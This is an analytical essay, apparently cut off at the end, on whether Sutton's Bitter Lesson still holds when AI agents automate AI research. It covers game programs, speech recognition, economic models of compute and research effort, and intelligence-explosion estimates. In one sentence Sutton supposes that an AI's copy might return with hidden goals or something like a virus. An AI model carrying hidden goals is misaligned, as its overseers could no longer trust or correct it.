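# Whether the Bitter Lesson Would Still Hold Once AI Systems Do AI Research

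## Sutton's argument and the question it leaves open

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually outperform programs built on people's knowledge of a task. He based this on seventy years of artificial intelligence (AI) research, all of it done by human researchers, who were slow and few. AI systems have now begun to do some of the research, so a laboratory can get more research done by using the same chips on which it trains its models. It is an open question whether the lesson holds under those conditions.

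Computation, or compute, is the processing that computer chips do, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A general method does not depend on facts about one task and keeps improving with more computation. Hand-built knowledge is the facts, rules or structure that a designer writes into a system instead of letting the system find them. In chess, the rule that an exposed king is in danger is hand-built knowledge. Trying each move and looking at what follows is a general method that would also work in many other games.

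Sutton's central claim is that general methods are ultimately the most effective, "by a large margin", because the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to plan as if the computation available to them will stay fixed, in which case adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a slightly longer time than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, by Raj Reddy and co-authors, describes Moore's law as doubling the computation that a given sum buys every 12 to 18 months. Over five years, that sum would buy between ten and thirty-two times as much.

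As computation gets cheaper, hand-built programs also run faster, so Sutton's argument depends on general methods gaining more from the extra computation than hand-built ones do. Sutton concedes that a researcher could in principle pursue both, but gives three reasons why this seldom works out. Time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, people grow attached to the approach they have invested in, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it worse at using computation. The first two reasons concern human researchers rather than programs, and they are the part of the argument that AI systems doing research could most easily undermine.

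Sutton sums up the history in four observations:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

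The lesson is bitter because the winning approach is so often the one that researchers did not want to win.

### Search and learning

Search means trying out possibilities and comparing the results. Suppose a program for the board game Go has to choose between two moves. It can play a hundred games to the end from each move, with random moves on both sides, and use the fraction of games won as an estimate of the move's value. Chance typically throws that estimate off by about five percentage points with a hundred games, but only about half a point with ten thousand. So a hundred times the computation lets the program tell apart moves that are much closer in quality.

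Random play is a poor guide to strong play, however. Monte Carlo tree search, the method that *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* describes, therefore keeps a growing tree of the move sequences it has tried. It simulates more of its later games along branches that have done well, and some versions add a bonus for branches they have hardly explored. One such version is certain to find the best move if it simulates enough games, though it may need a very large number.

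Learning means adjusting a program's internal numbers using data. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs v, the expected result, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. After the game, training adjusts the network's weights to reduce (z − v)², where z is the actual result. If the network gave 0.2 to a position and the player went on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training changes the weights slightly so that similar positions score higher. The network also learns to predict which moves the search will favour, and those predictions then guide the search. More computation allows the program to play more games and so make more corrections to its weights.

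More computation spent on search can partly make up for less spent on learning, and vice versa. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) reports a simple relationship, in experiments with AlphaZero on the board game Hex, between a reduction in training and the extra search at playing time needed to make up for it.

### Four cases

In chess, many programmers had spent years on methods that drew on human understanding of the game's structure. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with massive, deep search, examining about 200 million positions a second on custom-built chips. But it relied on human knowledge more than Sutton suggests. Michael Nielsen, in his notes on the essay, calls Deep Blue a hybrid and points out that it scored positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from experts' analysis of games its predecessors had lost. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer,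 2001) likewise credits the success of game programs to better understanding of the problems and new algorithms as well as to hardware.

AlphaZero, which came twenty years later, is the cleaner example. It began with only the rules, and after four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion engine with a handcrafted scoring function. During those four hours, 5,000 specialised chips did nothing but generate practice games. The fully trained version played Stockfish a hundred times without losing.

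Go programs stayed weak for longer than chess programs because nobody could write a good scoring rule for the game by hand. Counting material works well in chess, but the best rules anyone had found for Go judged positions at a beginner's level. Before Monte Carlo tree search arrived in 2006, the strongest programs ranked 6 kyu on a public Go server. Within a few years the leading tree-search program, Zen, had reached 4 dan, nine ranks higher and among the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players. Another program, MoGo, still got its best results by combining handcrafted knowledge with patterns learned from expert games. Self-play later made both unnecessary. AlphaZero did not even use the symmetries of the Go board, which its predecessors had exploited, and still won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

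The hand-built approach to speech recognition had an official programme. In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell recommended that researchers use many more sources of knowledge, on six levels from acoustics to meaning, and the US defence agency DARPA funded five years of work. One resulting system, Hearsay, combined separate modules, each covering a different area of knowledge, to guess what the speaker had said. Its rival Dragon used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the output of a chain of unseen states and takes its probabilities from recordings. Linguists correctly objected that no natural language works like that, but the approximation was good enough for recognising speech.

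Sutton says briefly that the statistical methods won, but their victory was slower than that suggests. According to Spicer (2021), in *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, the DARPA challenge itself was won by Harpy, whose distinctive idea was beam search, which keeps the most promising partial sentences and drops the rest. Sphinx combined beam search with Dragon's Markov models in 1987, and deep neural networks took over in the 2010s. Newell's levels also survived. According to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, designers nested them inside one large Markov process, so people still chose the system's overall structure and the system learned the rest from data.

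Sutton treats computer vision most briefly of his cases, in four sentences and without figures. Early researchers looked for edges, generalized cylinders (simple solids from which a program would reconstruct a shape) or SIFT features (hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image). Deep neural networks that learn their own features replaced all of these. Sutton says these networks use only convolution, which applies the same small filter at every place in the image, and certain invariances. His critics started from the claim that the networks use nothing else.

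### Two misreadings

Sutton's lesson is largely about which algorithms to look for, namely those that keep improving as computation grows. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a popular belief grew up around the essay under the slogan "Scale Is All You Need", as if algorithms did not matter, but Sutton's own account does not support this. In his account of speech recognition, massive computation changed the field only once somebody had found a way to use it. The match between AlphaZero and Stockfish is another example of algorithms mattering. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, but AlphaZero won because its network picked out the lines worth examining. It also gained more from extra thinking time.

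Sutton writes that hand-built knowledge "always helps in the short term", though some readers take him to mean that it never helps. His complaint is about what happens afterwards. He does not say how long the short term lasts, and Nielsen objects that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Nielsen guesses, though he claims no evidence for it, that a program built on AlphaZero's principles in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue. On that view, somebody who needed a strong chess program in 1997 would have been right to build the knowledge in.

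### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, about a week after the essay appeared. His main objection is that successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved to other parts of them. People designed convolution so that a network doesn't have to learn to recognize an object separately at each position in an image. Brooks thinks that making the network learn this itself would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the architecture and the training regime for most problems.

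People also assemble and label the training data, and Brooks counts this as another way of building in human knowledge. He gives the example of a self-driving car network that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. No person would make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red. A designer could fix it by building in a stage for handling colour or by training on a vast number of labelled pictures, and Brooks thinks both take the same amount of human knowledge. He also complained that training was becoming too expensive for universities, that Moore's law was slowing, and that the special chips meant to compensate also depended on human analysis of particular networks. He thought the better lesson is to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

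Shimon Whiteson of Oxford, whose comments appear in Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, saw the same history as ordinary trial and error. In his view, researchers tried many ways of incorporating human knowledge, threw out the 99% that failed, and kept the rest, which matters as much to modern AI as computation does.

A defender of Sutton can accept much of this. Sutton names convolution as something that modern networks keep. He wants designers to build in the "meta-methods" by which a system discovers things, but not the discoveries themselves. Somebody has to invent those meta-methods. Convolution contains nothing about cats or stop signs, so it is fairly general. Labels are harder to reconcile with Sutton's argument because they do carry human knowledge of the task, but the same learning method can use labels for any task without a redesign. As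 for the price of computation, Nielsen agreed that Moore's law would fade gradually but still guessed that computation per unit of cost might improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades.

The defence is weakest where people know the structure of a problem exactly. Sutton lists symmetries among the things that designers should not build in. However, *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who measured neural networks that model physical forces and found that those with the right symmetries built in kept their advantage as scale grew. This is the opposite of the levelling-off in Sutton's third observation. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who sensibly argued that the lesson applies more to fields where human knowledge is weak or hard to put into mathematics.

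Brooks treats computation and human ingenuity as separate inputs. Katherine Bailey's *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) summarises a reply by Andy Kitchen, who held that building systems that learn better ways of learning requires both. Once AI systems supply the ingenuity, the two inputs begin to overlap, because the ingenuity then runs on computation as well. Brooks, Kitchen and Sutton did not address that situation in 2019. Sutton returned to the question in 2025, in remarks that the next section discusses.

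### AI research agents and three readings of the lesson

An AI research agent is a language model that proposes, codes, runs and judges machine-learning experiments with little or no human help. Such systems already work on board games, the kind of problem from which Sutton drew his first two cases. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), language models help to design programs that play these games. On a 13-by-13 Hex board, search guided by an explicit scoring rule won every game against search guided by a trained neural network, though it could not match a specialised neural engine. The trained network may have been weak, since it also lost every game to the scoring rule when neither side used search. This design work has a clear score, and it does not show what share of all AI research is now carried out by agents. A later section gives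 the laboratories' own figures for that share.

Whether the lesson still holds with such agents depends on what one takes the lesson to be, and Sutton's essay supports three separate claims. One is that developers should give a system general methods for search and learning and let it discover the facts of the task. Another is that researchers should spend their money and time on methods that will benefit from the computation of the coming years, even when built-in knowledge would produce results sooner.

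With AI research agents, one of these two could hold without the other. Suppose that a laboratory spends heavily on computation for its agents, and the agents write a system that is full of rules for a single task and beats every general method at it. Computation would have been the better use of the budget, but the lesson would have failed as a guide to building systems, because the best system would rely on task-specific rules, written by an AI instead of a human expert.

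The remaining claim is historical. In the seventy years up to 2019, researchers who scaled up search and learning overtook those who built their own knowledge into their systems. Nothing agents do in the future can refute that, but the record covers a narrower range of problems than it seems to. Bailey suspects that any well-defined measure of success favours search and learning almost by its nature, and all four of Sutton's cases had such a measure. Nielsen cites an exception among computational problems, the factoring of large integers, where human understanding has brought far greater gains than Moore's law.

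## The case for and against a reversal when the researchers are AI systems

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview for his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether the lesson would still apply after artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Patel took the essay to mean that hand-tuning by human researchers scales much worse than computation, not that it is useless, and Sutton agreed. Patel argued that AGI would change that comparison because each new researcher would be a program running on chips, so the number of researchers would grow as fast as computation. With millions of them, he suggested, it might make sense to return to "good old-fashioned AI", in which designers write out the knowledge that a system needs.

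Sutton first asked how the AGI in this story had come about. When Patel told him to suppose that general methods had produced it, Sutton replied, "Then we're done", and objected that Patel was using AGI to get AGI again. Patel said he meant superhuman skill at particular tasks. Sutton answered that if the AGIs were not already superhuman, the knowledge they passed on would not be superhuman either.

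Patel then brought up DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo already played better than any person, and AlphaZero, which had a different design, played better still. Sutton said AlphaZero was better because it learned from experience without human knowledge, and he asked why anyone would bring in other agents' expertise when learning from experience had worked so well. Patel asked again whether adding complexity would still be a false path with billions or trillions of AI researchers. Sutton replied that the lesson was an empirical observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70.

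### How well Sutton's answers hold up

If the aim of AI research is a general method that can learn anything, finding one would end the search, but specialized programs would still be useful. People already have general intelligence, and they still write chess engines and tax software because a program made for one job does it faster and more cheaply than a person thinking it through. An AGI would have the same reason to write such programs.

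AI systems may also take over much of the research before anything Sutton would call AGI exists. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that he reluctantly expects the full automation of AI research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. These are forecasts, and Clark's company sells such systems. But if the forecasts are roughly right, there will be a period when researchers are plentiful and the general method is still unfinished. Patel's question matters most in that period, and "we're done" does not answer it.

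Sutton's point about superhuman knowledge holds only for a system that can only repeat its teacher. Designers can build a system that is better at a task than they are. Deep Blue's programmers could not have beaten Kasparov at chess, but their scoring features, combined with deep search, helped to produce a program that did. Large numbers of AI systems with ordinary research judgement could also contribute by testing thousands of designs that no human team would have time to try.

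The Go programs are Sutton's best evidence. AlphaGo learned first from the games of strong human players and then by playing itself. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and the rules. After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. After forty days, it beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger version that had also started from human games, by 89 to 11. AlphaZero, which dropped the remaining assumptions specific to Go, then beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

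However, these programs differed in more than their use of human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero also had a newer type of neural network, and it used one network instead of the original AlphaGo's two. DeepMind estimated that each change added about 600 Elo points, a lead that means winning roughly 97 games in 100. Master is a fairer comparison, because it shared Zero's basic network and training method but still used human games and some hand-designed features. Zero's 89–11 win over Master corresponds to a lead of about 360 points, and Zero's long training run may account for part of that.

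So human ingenuity seems to have contributed at least as much to the improvement as removing human knowledge did. This only partly supports Patel, though, because neither of the two design changes was specific to Go. The new type of network had come from image recognition. The researchers had used their ingenuity to develop a better general method, as Sutton thinks researchers should.

The sequence also provides little evidence about knowledge that AI systems find for themselves. AlphaZero discarded knowledge that came from people, which was worth doing because self-play could find better knowledge. In Patel's scenario, the designers could use what AlphaZero had found.

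Sutton concedes the most in his last answer. If the lesson is only a historical pattern, it doesn't predict anything about AI researchers. But his 2019 essay also explains the pattern by comparing the growth of computation with the length of a research project. One can check whether that explanation still applies when projects become much shorter.

### The timing argument

Sutton faulted researchers for planning as if computation were constant. Whether that is a mistake depends on how long a project lasts.

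Suppose that a laboratory's computation grows fivefold a year because it buys more and better chips. The laboratory would then have 25 times as much computation at the end of a two-year project as at the start, but less than 1% more at the end of a two-day project.

Suppose a tailored design improves results as much as tripling the computation would. If computation grows fivefold a year, that growth alone provides the same gain after ln 3 / ln 5 ≈ 0.68 years, or about eight months. If human researchers need two years to build the design, a general method reaches the same results about sixteen months before they finish. If AI researchers build it in two days, it stays ahead for about eight months, and then they can build another for the larger machines then available.

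The fivefold rate is only an illustration, and it includes growing budgets. Sutton's 2019 argument rested on the falling price of computation, which is a slower trend. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he assumes that computation doubles every 18 months, or grows about a hundredfold in ten years. The table repeats the calculation at that rate.

| | Fivefold growth a year | Doubling every 18 months |
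|---|---|---|
| Growth during a two-year project | 25-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Growth during a two-day project | 0.9% | 0.25% |
| Time until growth matches a threefold gain | 8 months | 29 months |

If only the price of compute changes, even the two-year project finishes slightly ahead, and its design stays useful for nearly five more months. That is little benefit for two years of work, but it means that Sutton's argument holds only if budgets also rise or the wait is longer than the "slightly longer time than a typical research project" that he allowed. A design that took two days would stay ahead for well over two years. Slow growth in compute favours tailored designs whoever builds them, but under fast growth only a very quick designer can benefit from them.

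The example assumes that the tailored system stays at the same level while the general method keeps improving, which follows Sutton's third observation that the gains from built-in knowledge level off. If a design tripled the value of any amount of computation, growth in computation would never erase its advantage, and human researchers would have had good reason to build it too. The symmetries described in the previous section seem to work this way, since they kept their advantage as networks that model physical forces grew. The timing argument therefore matters only for knowledge that goes out of date, where having AI researchers does affect whether it is worth building in.

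A more practical problem is that two days may not be enough. An agent can write code in minutes, but it cannot make a month-long training run finish sooner. If a design's advantage appears only in large runs, developing it will take months whether people or AI systems do the research. The easy gains may also run out, so that the fifth rebuild yields much less than a threefold gain. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts broadly similar friction throughout automated AI research. It says models will become central to developing their successors, but that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

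Patel has used a similar argument about timing against present practice. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, he writes, all this preparation is pointless. By the reasoning above, it is pointless only if the environments take long to build relative to how long they stay useful. An Excel environment that takes a team of experts a year to build is a bad investment if self-teaching models are a year away, but one that agents can build overnight might pay for itself within weeks.

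### The cost of AI researchers

AI researchers, unlike human ones, need computation for their thinking as well as their experiments, so every hour that an agent spends on a tailored design uses chips that could have been training a general system. Sutton raised this choice in his interview with Patel. An AI that receives more computation could use it to become more capable, or it could send a copy of itself to learn about something else and report back. Sutton found this question more interesting than whether the lesson would still hold, and said he didn't know the answer. He also warned that the copy might bring back hidden goals or something like a virus, which could damage the original.

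If agents use a fraction f of a laboratory's computation to tailor a design to a single task, 1 − f remains for training. The design then has to deliver a gain of more than a factor of 1/(1 − f) to make up for the computation the agents used. If they use a fifth, the gain has to be more than a factor of 1.25. A threefold gain is enough as long as they use less than two thirds.

Tailored designs do much worse when there are many tasks. Suppose a laboratory cares about fifty tasks, and producing a design for each one takes 1% of its computation. The agents then use half of the total, and every design has to double performance, in the same sense, to make up for the computation they used. One improvement to the general system would have helped with all fifty tasks. The calculation leaves out how easily research effort can replace computation, which the economic models in the next section address.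 But it suggests that tailoring would first be worthwhile on a few valuable tasks where a design takes little computation and the gain is large.

The agents could also look for better general methods, as Sutton recommends. He told Sequoia Capital that AI does need "fancy algorithms", so long as they scale with computation. Such improvements become more valuable as computation grows, while a tailored design like the one in the timing example loses its value in months.

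I think this is the hardest objection for Patel to answer, because having more researchers makes both kinds of research cheaper and does not by itself favour tailoring.

His best reply is that good general ideas get harder to find, so at some point an additional researcher is more useful working on a tailored design. Nobody knows how soon that point would come.

### Whether tailored parts would still get in the way

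Sutton also held that built-in knowledge gets in the way of later scaling. When Patel asked why a system could not start from human knowledge and then learn from experience, Sutton repeated the essay's view that this fails in practice because people get locked into their own approach. He said he was speculating about the psychology.

If human researchers hold on to tailored methods out of pride and habit, AI researchers might avoid the problem. An agent has no career invested in last month's code, and it can rewrite a system from scratch in less time than a human team would need to agree to do it. A tailored part that takes two days to build won't hold back progress for long if the agents discard it when more compute becomes available.

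But people can get locked into a method for other reasons. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, told Sequoia Capital that a fundamentally new approach almost always makes results worse before it makes them better. In his view, the large laboratories cannot accept that because they depend on a product that has to keep improving. An AI research agent could easily get stuck in the same way. If it tests thousands of changes a day and keeps only those that raise its score, it will reject the first, clumsy version of a better method. Whether agents avoid getting locked in therefore depends largely on how their evaluator treats changes that make results worse at first.

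### Confirming the lesson one level up

A defender of Sutton could also deny that a tailored system built by AI would be a counterexample. Sutton wrote that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us". If an AI research agent tries ten thousand designs for a task and keeps the best one, it has found that design by search. The design may contain many rules about the task, but no person wrote them.

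Game programs already show this pattern. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, also learns to predict what its moves will lead to. Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that MuZero was a general framework for training specialists, since each game needed its own separately trained network. Sutton replied that its designers had not tried to make one agent for all the games. Either way, nobody regards MuZero's specialised networks as evidence against the bitter lesson.

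Sutton's remarks about current systems support this defence. He told Patel that nothing in the standard training procedure makes a network generalise well, that is, apply what it learned in one situation correctly in another. When networks do generalise well, he said, it is because researchers tried different things until something worked. He complained that the field has very few automated techniques for improving generalisation. An AI research agent that did this trial and error in place of human researchers would be such a technique.

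The Algorithmic Bridge goes further and argues that there is no reason to exempt AI research from the lesson. It suggests that an AI might learn to change the numbers inside a neural network directly, instead of doing research as a human does, by writing code and adjusting settings. On this view, today's research agents are a hand-designed method that a more scalable one will replace.

This defence fits any result, because the lesson holds if general systems win and still holds, one level up, if tailored systems win. Avoiding this problem requires separating the lesson's advice on spending from its advice on building systems, as the previous section did.

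How the agent arrived at its design also matters. An agent that writes down a rule from a textbook is doing what the builders of Hearsay did in the 1970s, but faster, while one that generates many rules and keeps those that pass a test is searching. Most research agents do some of both. A later section covers the programs they write.

### Human knowledge and knowledge found by AI

The textbook case is a real possibility because today's AI research agents are language models, which learned most of what they know from human text. Sutton is unsure whether such models are an example of the bitter lesson. He told Patel that they clearly use massive computation and will scale with it up to the limits of the internet, but that they are also a way to put in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of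 an approach that relied on human knowledge and was eventually surpassed.

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, the language researcher Anna Rogers (2026) asks whose knowledge the lesson excludes. Sutton's essay is about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system and doesn't address the knowledge of the people who wrote its training data. A Go program can generate as many games as needed, all equally informative, but somebody has to write a text before a model can learn from it. Rogers thinks that text written by models can teach the form of a summary but cannot supply new facts. In the essay version, she compares selecting training data for particular benchmarks to the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern.

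She concludes that dependence on people is unavoidable wherever human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to capture. This seems right for law, customs or current events, but it is less clear for AI research, where an agent can often test an idea by running an experiment.

Javed makes a related complaint about synthetic data, which laboratories generate to get beyond the limits of the internet. In the Sequoia Capital interview he asked who would produce it if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. When a host suggested using measured performance to decide which data were good, he replied that a human would still have to work out what to generate. That is true of a laboratory with human researchers, but in Patel's scenario the agents would do this work. Javed's objection therefore assumes that humans are still needed, which is the point in dispute.

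Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one, and its errors will matter. This objection applies whether humans or AI systems make the data. But machine learning is unusual because training runs happen on computers, so an agent can study real ones, at least on a small scale.

In June 2026, Sutton argued that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. This is a serious objection to a language model working alone, but a research agent also has an evaluator that runs the code and returns a score. Sutton had already accepted something similar for mathematics when he told Patel that a system there can have the goal of finding a proof. Where AI research has an equally clear test,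 the model can propose ideas it learned from people and the test can show which are wrong, but Sutton's objection still holds for research without such a test.

The timing argument does not depend on the agents having new ideas. If agents can fit a known human idea to a task in two days, where a human team would have needed two years, the design will be useful before growth in computation overtakes it. Original discoveries still matter, because a system limited to human ideas may eventually run out of gains.

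Sutton has no objection to AI systems inheriting knowledge from other AI systems. He told Patel that being able to copy what one agent has learned into the next would be a huge saving, and much more important than learning from people. In 2026 he repeated to Sequoia Capital that developers will copy an experienced agent and let it keep learning, and he insisted that prior knowledge and learning should work together. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier question about why anyone would bring in other agents' expertise. The two positions are consistent if he cares about whether the system can keep correcting what it inherits. Knowledge in a network that keeps learning can change when experience shows it is wrong, but a rule that an AI designer has written into a program stays the same until somebody rewrites it, so the speed of rewriting becomes decisive.

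### Later positions

Patel moved somewhat closer to Sutton's view after the interview. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he accepted that current models learn nothing during deployment, where they use most of their computation, and that they depend on human data that will run out. He still thought human data was a useful starting point. Using a comparison from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, he likened it to fossil fuels, which civilisation needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. AlphaGo started from human games and still became superhuman. He wrote that human data stops helping much at a large enough scale, but is not necessarily harmful.

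In 2026, Sutton kept to his view of language models but left the outcome open. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he treated them as both an example of the lesson and a counterexample, and said that "we just have to see" whether an opposing approach replaces them. He predicted that future textbooks would recommend building in some good domain knowledge, along with methods that let an agent's knowledge grow without limit. He proposes an architecture called OaK, in which an agent sets itself problems, learns ways to solve them and uses those solutions to build a model of the world. He thinks the core of such an agent might fit into about five pages of code.

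Sutton could not show the audience OaK working at large scale, because it needs networks that keep learning without losing what they already know. He said nobody has a reliable way to do that yet. That July he and Javed announced a company, Oak Lab, to work on the problem. In the announcement, which BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes, Sutton called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and said it needs fundamentally new ideas.

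Those ideas might come from Oak Lab's small human team or from AI research agents elsewhere. Patel expects that if language models reach AGI first, the successors they build will almost certainly be based on Sutton's vision. In that case, the first major product of automated research would be a more general learner, and any return to tailored systems would mean competing with it.

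## Economic models of research effort and computation

In economic terms, Patel's question is how well extra research effort can substitute for scarce computation. A laboratory uses both to produce AI progress. AI systems could multiply the research effort many times over, but progress would keep pace with it only if researchers could find good ideas without needing many more chips to test them.

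Studies of this question usually assume that the hardware is fixed. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace while the stock of chips stays the same. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, count everything except the chips as software, including training methods, data and the control code around a model. Sutton faulted researchers for assuming fixed computation, which makes built-in knowledge attractive. During such an explosion, that assumption would be true.

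### What effort can do when computation is fixed

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In AI research, Y is the speed of software progress, K is the computation available for experiments, and L is research effort by people or AI systems. Each is expressed as a multiple of its level today, so K = L = 1 gives Y = 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, determines how much computation counts relative to effort. The parameter ρ, which is at most 1, determines how easily one input can replace the other.

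The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If it is above 1, economists call the inputs substitutes, and a laboratory can get by with much less of one if it has enough of the other. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and whichever is scarce limits output.

Suppose both inputs have equal weight (a = 0.5) and K stays at 1 while L grows. With ρ = −1, the formula simplifies to Y = 2L/(L + 1). A hundred times the effort then makes progress 200/101 ≈ 1.98 times as fast, and no amount of effort can more than double it. For any negative ρ, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so Y has a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ), which is 0.5^(−5) = 32 when ρ = −0.2. With ρ above 0, L^ρ keeps growing and there is no ceiling. There is also no ceiling at ρ = 0, where the function becomes Y = √(K·L).

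| ρ | Elasticity | Speed with 100 times the effort | Speed with a million times the effort | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's pessimistic case, which is based on an analogy with manufacturing. Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US factories, or a ρ of roughly −0.4. If AI research worked the same way, unlimited research effort with compute held fixed would make it less than six times as fast. Epoch knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

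### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to provide one from the laboratories' purchases. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computation for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Because Anthropic and DeepSeek are young companies, this gave only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year.

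Their method relies on changes in relative prices. When chips become cheaper relative to staff, a laboratory that can easily substitute computation for people will buy much more computation per employee. A laboratory that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change the ratio.

The baseline model uses raw computation as the research input. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, meaning that computation per employee rises by about 2.6% when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computation. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, so computation would impose no ceiling.

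The second model counts experiments instead of arithmetic operations. A new method may need testing at close to the size of the leading models, and those models keep growing. If a laboratory's research computation and the computation needed to train its models both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these tests than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided research computation by training computation. The estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

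The same purchases can support both results because the price of computation relative to wages fell by one measure and rose by another. Arithmetic operations became far cheaper relative to researchers' time, and computation's share of spending grew, as we would expect if one input can replace the other. But tests at the size of the leading models became more expensive relative to wages, because the models grew faster than chip prices fell. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their budgets on these tests, which suggests that they could not do without them.

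The second result is less secure than the first because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computation at most firms. They set it at a third of training computation for every firm and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter if it stayed constant. But a constant fraction also means that the number of large experiments never varies in the data, although the model is supposed to measure the effect of having more of them. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

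The baseline result also depends on how the price of computation is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their checks as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on research speed. However, the difference between 0.89 and 1 is within the margin of error, and with equal weights the ceiling would be more than 300 times today's speed, so only a very large increase in effort would bring research near it.

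### Returns to research effort

Even with enough computation, AI research could slow down because researchers find the easy ideas first. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2. Doubling efficiency means halving the computation a system needs to reach a given level of performance.

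Eth and Davidson use an example to explain why r = 1 is the threshold for acceleration. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI software. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, longer than the two months the first doubling took. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

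Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, and twice as many researchers are available to supply it. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/r)/2, so it stays constant when r = 1. If the first doubling takes 30 days and r is 0.7, the next three take about 40, 54 and 73 days. If r is 3, they take about 19, 12 and 7.5 days. Physical limits would eventually end any acceleration.

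If research effort and computation are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, an r above 1 is not enough for an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require each improvement to make the next proportional gain easier to find. If that were true, a human research team of constant size could already have caused one, which they consider fairly implausible.

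Researchers estimate r by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in the number of people working on it. Epoch estimates r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. For AI software as a whole, Eth and Davidson guessed a range of 1 to 4, then lowered it to 0.5 to 2 because computation was also growing when the historical gains were made.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) makes the adjustments one at a time:

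- The estimate starts from the 1.4 for image recognition.
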